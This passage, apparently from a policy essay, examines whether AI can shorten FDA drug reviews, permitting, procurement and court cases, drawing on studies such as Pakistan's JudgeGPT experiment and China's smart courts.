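| Treating the last patient for a year and producing first results | November 2028 to December 2029 | 13 |
| Preparing the application | December 2029 to March 2030 | 3 |
| FDA review | March to September 2030 | 6 |

If Elsa made the review instant, the drug would arrive after 42 months instead of 48, or 1.14 times faster. If AI also wrote the application overnight, the wait would fall to 39 months. (A six-month review is itself optimistic. At the FDA's usual pace for priority drugs, approval would come in November 2030.)

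The FDA affects the other 39 months far more, through the evidence it requires. Insilico Medicine reported that in an earlier trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks. Phase 3 follows each patient for 52 weeks. Following them for half as long would bring approval forward by six months, as much as an instant review would. Amodei's proposal to use simulated control groups could save more time. If simulated patients replaced half of the 320 and enrolment continued at the same pace, enrolment would take 13 months less.

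AI could supply the analysis to support shorter trials or simulated patients. But even if AI read applications faster, somebody at the FDA would still have to decide that either is good enough for a disease that gets worse over years, and would take the blame if it wasn't.

### Permits

A building permit involves more document work and fewer open questions than a new drug, so AI should do better there. The most impressive number comes from *Breaking Bureaucracy with Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the libertarian Cato Institute, which reports that completion times for residential permits in Honolulu fell by 70% after the city brought in a system to streamline them. If that measures the time from filing to final permit, the result would support Shulman's argument. But the essay is making a case for AI, and it doesn't give the number of days before and after or describe what else the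 city changed.

The US Department of Energy is testing a similar tool, AI4IX, on applications to connect power plants to the grid. It flags missing paperwork, catches mistakes and handles some of the correspondence, but it cannot help where the grid has no spare capacity. Paperwork is a sensible place to start because an incomplete form often sends an applicant to the back of the queue, and an AI that wrongly flags a page as missing does little harm.

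Environmental reviews of construction projects can take six years, according to the Cato Institute. AI could cut the time spent writing the documents, but the field surveys, comment periods and arguments between agencies would remain. If AI helps opponents write longer and better objections, agencies may have to write longer documents to answer them.

There do not seem to be any published measurements of how AI has changed decision times in federal environmental review or nuclear licensing. Such measurements will be slow to arrive, because a project that files today might wait several years for a decision, and there are too few reactor applications for a simple comparison of averages. Until then, figures for how quickly an AI can draft a chapter of an application are worth distrusting, because drafting speed is easy to measure and may have little effect on when a licence is issued.

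### Procurement

Agencies that want AI usually have to buy it, through the same slow procurement process that AI might speed up. Contractors built or helped build 72% of the fully deployed federal AI uses whose developers Brookings could identify. Budgeting begins a year and a half before the fiscal year, so by the end of that year an agency is working from a plan that is two and a half years old. Few officials could have specified in early 2024 what AI they would need in late 2026. The federal Technology Modernization Fund, which exists partly to get around this problem, has paid for more than 60 projects, but critics say its application process is difficult.

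AI could also speed up purchasing, because writing a specification, checking that bids are complete and comparing them against published criteria are mostly document work. But there is no evidence that it has shortened the time from advertising a contract to awarding it. Vendors' figures for drafting time are not enough to establish this, because the contract can't be awarded until the bidding period ends, however quickly the specification was written.

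AI could also make bids easier to prepare, and the extra bids could cancel out the time it saves officials. If officials spend 20 hours on each of five bids, a contract takes 100 hours to evaluate. If AI halves the time per bid but the number of bids rises to 15, the total rises to 150 hours. The buyer may get a better price from the added competition, unless most of the new bids come from firms that can't do the job.

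AI also lets losing bidders protest more cheaply. In the United States they can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which has 100 days to decide, and the contracting agency usually has to hold the contract in the meantime. In 2025 the GAO found that some protests cited decisions that did not exist, a common mistake of language models, and its lawyers had to spend time looking for each one. But a handful of cases doesn't show that AI has increased the total number of protests.

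In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, put an AI system called Diella in his cabinet as minister for public procurement and presented it as a way to end corruption. Published results showing whether Albania now awards contracts faster or more honestly are hard to find, so the appointment is weak evidence that a government can hand decisions to AI. Software can score bids by fixed criteria, but people still write the criteria, and a corrupt official can write them to fit a favoured company.

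### Too few people or too many rules

Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the civic technology group Code for America, is among the best-known advocates of state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Her 2023 book *Recoding America* describes a claims processor at California's unemployment office who had worked there for 17 years and still called himself the new guy, because the colleagues who really knew the rules had been there longer. An office like that is short of staff, but new recruits will be little help for years. Pahlka argues that governments keep adding requirements and rarely remove any, and that officials learn to protect themselves by following procedure whether or not it gets results.

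AI has an obvious use here, because it can learn in minutes the rules that took the claims processor 17 years to learn. That supports Shulman's view that much of the bottleneck is skilled labour, as do staff shortages at the FDA. The agency hired 24 people towards its agreed targets in fiscal 2025, down from 100 the year before, although its fee income rose by 6%. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026, and quotes a lawyer who doesn't expect the shortages to end soon.

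The agency has also lost staff whose work AI replaces less easily. Many managers with decades of experience took early retirement in 2025. An expert told PharmaVoice that these managers had the competence "to be flexible, to be creative, to take risks" when an application did not fit the usual pattern. A language model may well suggest a good way to handle an odd case, but a manager who accepts the suggestion needs enough standing to defend an exception. Brookings found that managers' backing also mattered for adopting AI, since federal technologists who got beyond a pilot often had a supervisor who explicitly allowed them to experiment.

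San Francisco has tried using AI to cut rules instead of to handle the work they create. The city worked with Stanford University's RegLab, which researches regulation and governance, on a tool to search its municipal code of nearly 16 million words for reports that the law requires officials to write. The search found 528 such reports, and the city chose 140 of them for removal, according to the Cato Institute. People had to make that choice by asking who still used each report, and repeal also needs political support.

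Rules survive mainly because somebody benefits from them, or because no politician gains much by spending time on a repeal. Finding the useless ones was probably never the hardest part. The Cato essay says that one person would need three and a half years to read the whole code of federal regulations. Ten people could do it in about four months, at a trivial cost by the standards of the federal budget. Careful analysis takes longer than reading, and AI makes it far cheaper, but if a lack of readers had been the main obstacle, some government would have hired them long ago. The 140 reports are an easier case than a rule that lets neighbours block a building, because that rule has defenders and hardly anyone will campaign to keep reports that nobody reads.

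AI could make repeal less likely. San Francisco might have kept all 528 reports and let a language model write them. That would have saved staff nearly as much time and removed the pressure to abolish the useless ones. Similarly, a developer whose AI fills in a 300-page form overnight has less reason to complain about its length, and legislators have less reason to worry about adding another 100 pages. The extra pages are harmless if they only require text, but they become expensive if one of them requires a new field survey.

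Repeal may also raise growth by less than its supporters hope. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, cites research by Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok which found that federal regulation alone could not explain why American business has become less dynamic. Other possible causes are slower growth in the labour supply and the slower spread of ideas from leading firms to the rest. But the finding concerns federal rules, and many of the limits on building are local.

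## Courts in common-law countries and in China

Even if an agency issues a permit in a month, a neighbour's challenge can keep it in court for years. Businesses also depend on courts to settle ordinary disputes over bills and contracts. Courts are a harder test of Shulman's argument than permit offices, because the parties have a right to a judge's attention as well as to a decision.

### A civil case from filing to appeal

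Suppose a builder sues a customer over an unpaid bill. The builder files a claim setting out the facts and the legal grounds, and the customer files a defence. This is mostly drafting, and AI can do nearly all of it for either side. The two sides then exchange evidence. AI can search ten thousand emails for the few that mention the price, but it can't establish what the builder and customer agreed on site if nobody wrote it down. At the hearing, AI can transcribe and translate testimony. Afterwards, it can summarise the evidence and draft a judgment, and if the customer loses and appeals, it can draft the grounds of appeal.

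Two rights limit how much AI can speed up courts. Each side may put its case to an independent judge and question the other side's witnesses, which can go no faster than people can talk. The losing side also has a right to reasons for the decision, so that an appeal court can check whether the judge got the law wrong. AI can write plausible reasons for either outcome, so the reasons are useful only if they are the ones that persuaded the judge.

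Suppose the judge spends one day on the hearing and two days reading and writing. If AI cuts the two days to half a day, the judge can decide twice as many cases. Even if AI cuts them to nothing, the judge can decide only three times as many, because the hearing still takes a day. The possible gain is larger for the many civil cases that settle or are decided on written submissions alone.

### What the rules allow

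The current guidance for judges in England and Wales is the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025). It suggests AI may help with summarising long texts and administrative work, but warns against using it for legal research or analysis, according to the law firm Wiggin's note *AI and the Judiciary*. Judges must check AI output against primary sources and remain personally responsible for anything issued in their name, as the UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025) explains. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice, has compared AI to a chain saw, which is useful in the right hands and "super-dangerous" in the wrong ones, in a speech quoted by the immigration law service EIN.

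In 2025, India's Kerala High Court told district judges not to use AI to reach findings or decide cases. Singapore's courts let people use generative AI to prepare the documents they file, usually without declaring it, but hold them responsible for the contents.

American practice is less settled. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, say the federal judiciary's interim guidance bans drafting opinions with AI. But in 2025 the courts' administrative office told the Senate that the guidance lets judges experiment with AI and says they should not delegate decisions to it. An American judge writing in Judicature, a legal journal, has tried using AI to summarise evidence and draft factual findings. Albright, a federal judge, writes in *Judges On AI* that the main benefit is in administrative work and in organising material before a hearing, which would leave judges more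 time for contested issues. Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, calls the tools now available to judges unsatisfactory and wants the judiciary to run its own secure system for testing the best models.

None of these rules lets AI decide a case. A judge who approved AI drafts without checking them, as Shulman expects officials to do, would break most of the rules, but this would be hard to detect.

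### Pakistan's experiment with JudgeGPT

The best evidence on how AI affects court throughput comes from Pakistan, which inherited the common law from Britain. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built an assistant called JudgeGPT on Pakistani statutes and rulings and randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. One group got the assistant and training in how to use it, another got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course.

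Districts where more judges had the assistant and the specific training resolved more cases. In a district where about a fifth of the judges had both, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell slightly, and treated judges did not report longer hours.

The size of the gain is hard to believe, though its direction is more credible. If a fifth of the judges produced all of a 6.3% increase, they each resolved about 31% more cases on average. But they logged in only about 60 times in 40 weeks and typed about 200 requests, or five a week. They may have passed on what they learned to colleagues, or the estimate may reflect other differences between districts. The experiment randomised judges, but the case records cover whole districts and include only one year after the training began.

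If the reported gain is accurate, the same gain in all 118 courts in the experiment would add about 218,000 decisions a year. That is 12% of the roughly 1.85 million cases pending in Pakistan's trial courts in 2024, so clearing the backlog would take more than eight years even if filings did not increase.

### More people suing without a lawyer

Filings have increased in the United States, at least among people who represent themselves. Their share of federal civil cases stayed at around 11% for two decades and then rose steeply. Shah and Levy's figures, which leave out prisoners' cases, show what changed:

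| Self-represented federal cases | Before generative AI | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of civil cases | about 11% | 16.8% |
| Cases a year | 23,210 | 41,490 |
| Docket entries per case in the first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 |

Judges and their staff have more cases to deal with and more docket entries (motions, responses, orders and other events in the court's record) to read in each. The courts have nevertheless kept up, and the share of self-represented cases that end within 180 days is about what it was before the pandemic. This is probably partly because many of these cases are quick to dispose of. Judges dismiss about 60% of those that end within 180 days, nearly the same proportion as before the pandemic. Total filings have also grown little. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that average quarterly filings of all kinds rose by only 2.9% after the release of ChatGPT in November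 2022, while filings by plaintiffs without lawyers rose by 55%.

Whether AI caused the rise is less certain. The rise is concentrated in cases where drafting is most of the work, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and hardly appears in patent or securities cases. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. They don't claim to have proved causation, because everyone got access to chatbots at the same time, leaving no comparison group.

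Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, came closest to finding one. They used prisoners, who mostly can't use chatbots, and found that self-representation among everybody else rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 points after allowing for an earlier trend. They found no rise in California small claims, where the forms are short and a chatbot saves little work. (All three work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI.)

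Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that filings began to recover in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that household debt was rising over the same period. People who fall behind on their debts are more likely to need a court and less able to pay a lawyer. In 2025 the federal government also dropped much of its consumer and civil rights enforcement, which left individuals to sue for themselves. The comparison with prisoners doesn't rule out these explanations, because prisoners were largely insulated from those changes too.

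In Cohen-Sasson's data, the share of self-represented plaintiffs granted a fee waiver because they couldn't afford the filing fee fell from 42% to 36%, which is evidence against hardship as the main cause. AI drafting doesn't seem to account for the whole increase either. A 55% rise means that about 35% of the later filings are extra, but in the two categories where Cohen-Sasson examined the text, only about 14% of freely written complaints showed added signs of AI. That measure would miss people who asked a chatbot whether they had a case and then wrote the complaint themselves. AI is the most likely single cause of the surge, but nobody has established how much of it AI explains.

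The new plaintiffs don't seem to win more often. Complaints with signs of AI drafting cited more law, but among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61% of those with such complaints and 54% of the others. People with weak cases may be more likely to use a chatbot, so this doesn't show that AI made the complaints worse.

### Invented cases and the cost of checking

Lawyers also file documents containing AI's mistakes. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, describes an emergency motion full of fabricated citations that the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in a Manhattan bankruptcy court. Opposing lawyers caught the errors. Frey calls the time people spend on such checks a "verification tax". In court, this work falls partly on people who saved no time by using AI, because the judge and the opposing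 lawyer have to look up every case someone else's chatbot cited.

Courts have responded piecemeal. Frey cites a federal judge in Texas who requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any AI-drafted text by traditional research. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are close to shelving the effort to write national rules, partly because they cannot agree on how to define AI. Checking citations should get quicker, since software can confirm in seconds whether a case exists, but it takes longer to find out whether a real case supports the point it is cited for.

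### Arbitration as a way around the queue

Hammond imagines a future in which businesses avoid the courts by using private AI arbitration. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced a modest version, an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties agree to settle on documents alone. A human arbitrator reviews the result. This would suit the builder and the customer if their contract provides for it and neither needs to question a witness.

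Using AI in arbitration would do much less for the disputes that hold up large projects, because a neighbour who opposes a power station has not agreed to arbitrate. Arbitration also sends some work back to the courts. Chinese courts handled 21,000 cases reviewing arbitration in 2025, 12.8% more than the year before, according to the *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* (Zhu, 2026). If AI made arbitration much cheaper, people would probably ask courts to enforce or cancel more awards.

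### China's smart courts

In China, the government pushes courts to adopt technology. *China's Grand Design of People's Smart Courts*, a 2020 article, attributes the smart courts programme to the party-state rather than the courts, and finds that courts use AI both to strengthen control from above and to improve the formal quality of law. The Supreme People's Court introduced its own legal language model, Faxin, in November 2024 (Sprick 2026, *AI for China's Courts*). It has also built a single national platform through which the courts can supervise every case from start to finish.

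The earliest experiments were three internet courts, which opened in Hangzhou in 2017 and in Beijing and Guangzhou in 2018. They hear disputes over matters such as online shopping, loans and copyright, and the parties can file, submit evidence and attend hearings online. *Online Courts and the Expansion of Litigation* (Li, 2025) compared these cities with others and found that each internet court added about 1,695 cases every half-year. Making a lawsuit easier brought in disputes that people would otherwise have settled or dropped. The paper found no significant fall in the quality of decisions. Its data end in 2020, so they show the effect of online procedure, not language models, but language models could plausibly attract more cases in the same way by making drafting easier.

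Shenzhen has gone furthest in using language models. Its system covers 85 procedures, from filing to preparing documents. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes how judges there use it. The judge decides who should win, the model writes the reasoning for that result, and the judge revises it. A person still makes the decision, but giving reasons becomes a weaker check on it. A judge who has to write the reasons sometimes finds that the argument doesn't work and changes the decision, whereas a model given the result will usually find a way to justify it. Liu and Li warn that the procedure may reinforce what judges already believe, although their experiment with real judges gave mixed results.

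*AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng) reports that Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024. These are the court's own figures, and they measure how many cases judges handled, not how long decisions took, so "faster" in the title is misleading. The baseline is also doubtful. Zheng's figures imply 495 cases per judge in 2024, but China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025) gave an earlier figure of 49 a month, or 588 a year. If the higher figure is right for all judges, the increase in 2025 was 27%, not 50%.

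A judge who works 250 eight-hour days a year has about four hours per case when handling 495 cases, and two hours and 40 minutes when handling 744. The court says AI cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes. If each case needs one such document, that would explain about 55 of the 80 minutes saved per case. The rest could come from other automated steps, simpler cases, longer days or less careful reading, and the published averages don't distinguish between them.

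Independent research on narrower tools supports this. *AI-assisted courts, trial efficiency, and judicial effectiveness*, a University of Hong Kong thesis (Lou, 2025), finds that automatic transcription, and then trials without a clerk, made Chinese courts more efficient without adding to judges' workload. Transcription is a good early use of AI because people in the room can correct an error while they still remember what the witness said.

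Nationally, the backlog is still growing. Chinese courts accepted 37.5 million cases in 2025, 10.8% more than in 2024, and concluded 36.2 million, up 8.9%, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court 2025 Work Report* (2026). They accepted about 1.3 million more cases than they concluded, compared with roughly 0.6 million more a year earlier. An 8.9% annual increase in concluded cases is very fast for any court system, but filings grew faster. The rise in filings may have little to do with AI, since a weak economy or an easier filing process would also produce more lawsuits.

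Chinese judges are still responsible for their rulings. The Supreme People's Court set out the principle that AI only assists in 2022, and its president repeated it in March 2026 (Caixin Global, *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms*, 2026). England takes the same position, but a Chinese judge may find it harder to act on. A judge in Shenzhen has nearly three cases to finish each day, and so a strong incentive to accept an AI draft. In Kunshan, near Shanghai, a judge told the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) that AI had produced more than 70% of a draft judgment with a single click, and called its reasoning and outcome "highly satisfactory".

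China's local administration also uses AI, and the evidence again comes mostly from officials. Kunshan's police say AI has helped resolve 609 telephone and online fraud cases and raised efficiency more than fivefold, according to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. In one fraud case, the police system stopped a transfer of 500,000 yuan within ten minutes, then traced 87 linked accounts. Such work would normally take five or six officers two weeks. Speed matters a great deal in fraud cases because stolen money soon disappears. The police can block a transfer without first hearing the account holder, whereas a court has to hear both sides before it rules.

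### Whether faster judgments are good ones

Faster judgments help the economy only if they are right often enough for people to rely on them. In Pakistan the early signs are good. An AI evaluator, which two local lawyers helped validate, preferred the later judgment in 59% of comparisons for judges with the assistant and training, against 42% for judges without it. Mehmood and colleagues also found little sign of increased bias over gender or religion. The rate at which higher courts overturn these judgments will be a stricter test, but those results may take several years.

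Less evidence is available for China. One official measure is the number of protests, or formal challenges by prosecutors to a court's judgment. In 2025 the courts heard 8,728 protest cases, 15.3% fewer than in 2024, but revised 3,992 judgments, only 5.2% fewer. The share of protests that led to a revision rose from about 41% to 46%. Protest cases are far too small a sample of the 36 million cases concluded to show whether AI made judgments better or worse. Appeals are also an imperfect measure of whether parties accept judgments, since a losing party may decide not to appeal because it expects to lose again.

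Improving language models may not by itself make them fairer. *LLMS on TRIAL* (Hu et al., 2026) tested models on judicial decisions and found that neither size nor release date significantly affected their fairness, and that models that predicted more accurately were more biased. If every judge in a city used the same model to draft rulings, its bias would spread to all of them, and the appeal court might not correct it if it used that model too.

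Courts with stronger independence can learn something from China about which tools to use, but much less about how to get judges to use them. Transcription, translation and file summaries should save about as much time in English courts as in Chinese ones. But a Chinese court's leaders can require judges to use a system, monitor every case through it and compare the judges' output, while an English judge who distrusts the software can choose not to use it. Where judges have that choice, Pakistan's experiment suggests that providing the software on its own achieves little. Judges who had the assistant but took only the general course made about 25 requests each, compared with about 212 for those who received specific training.
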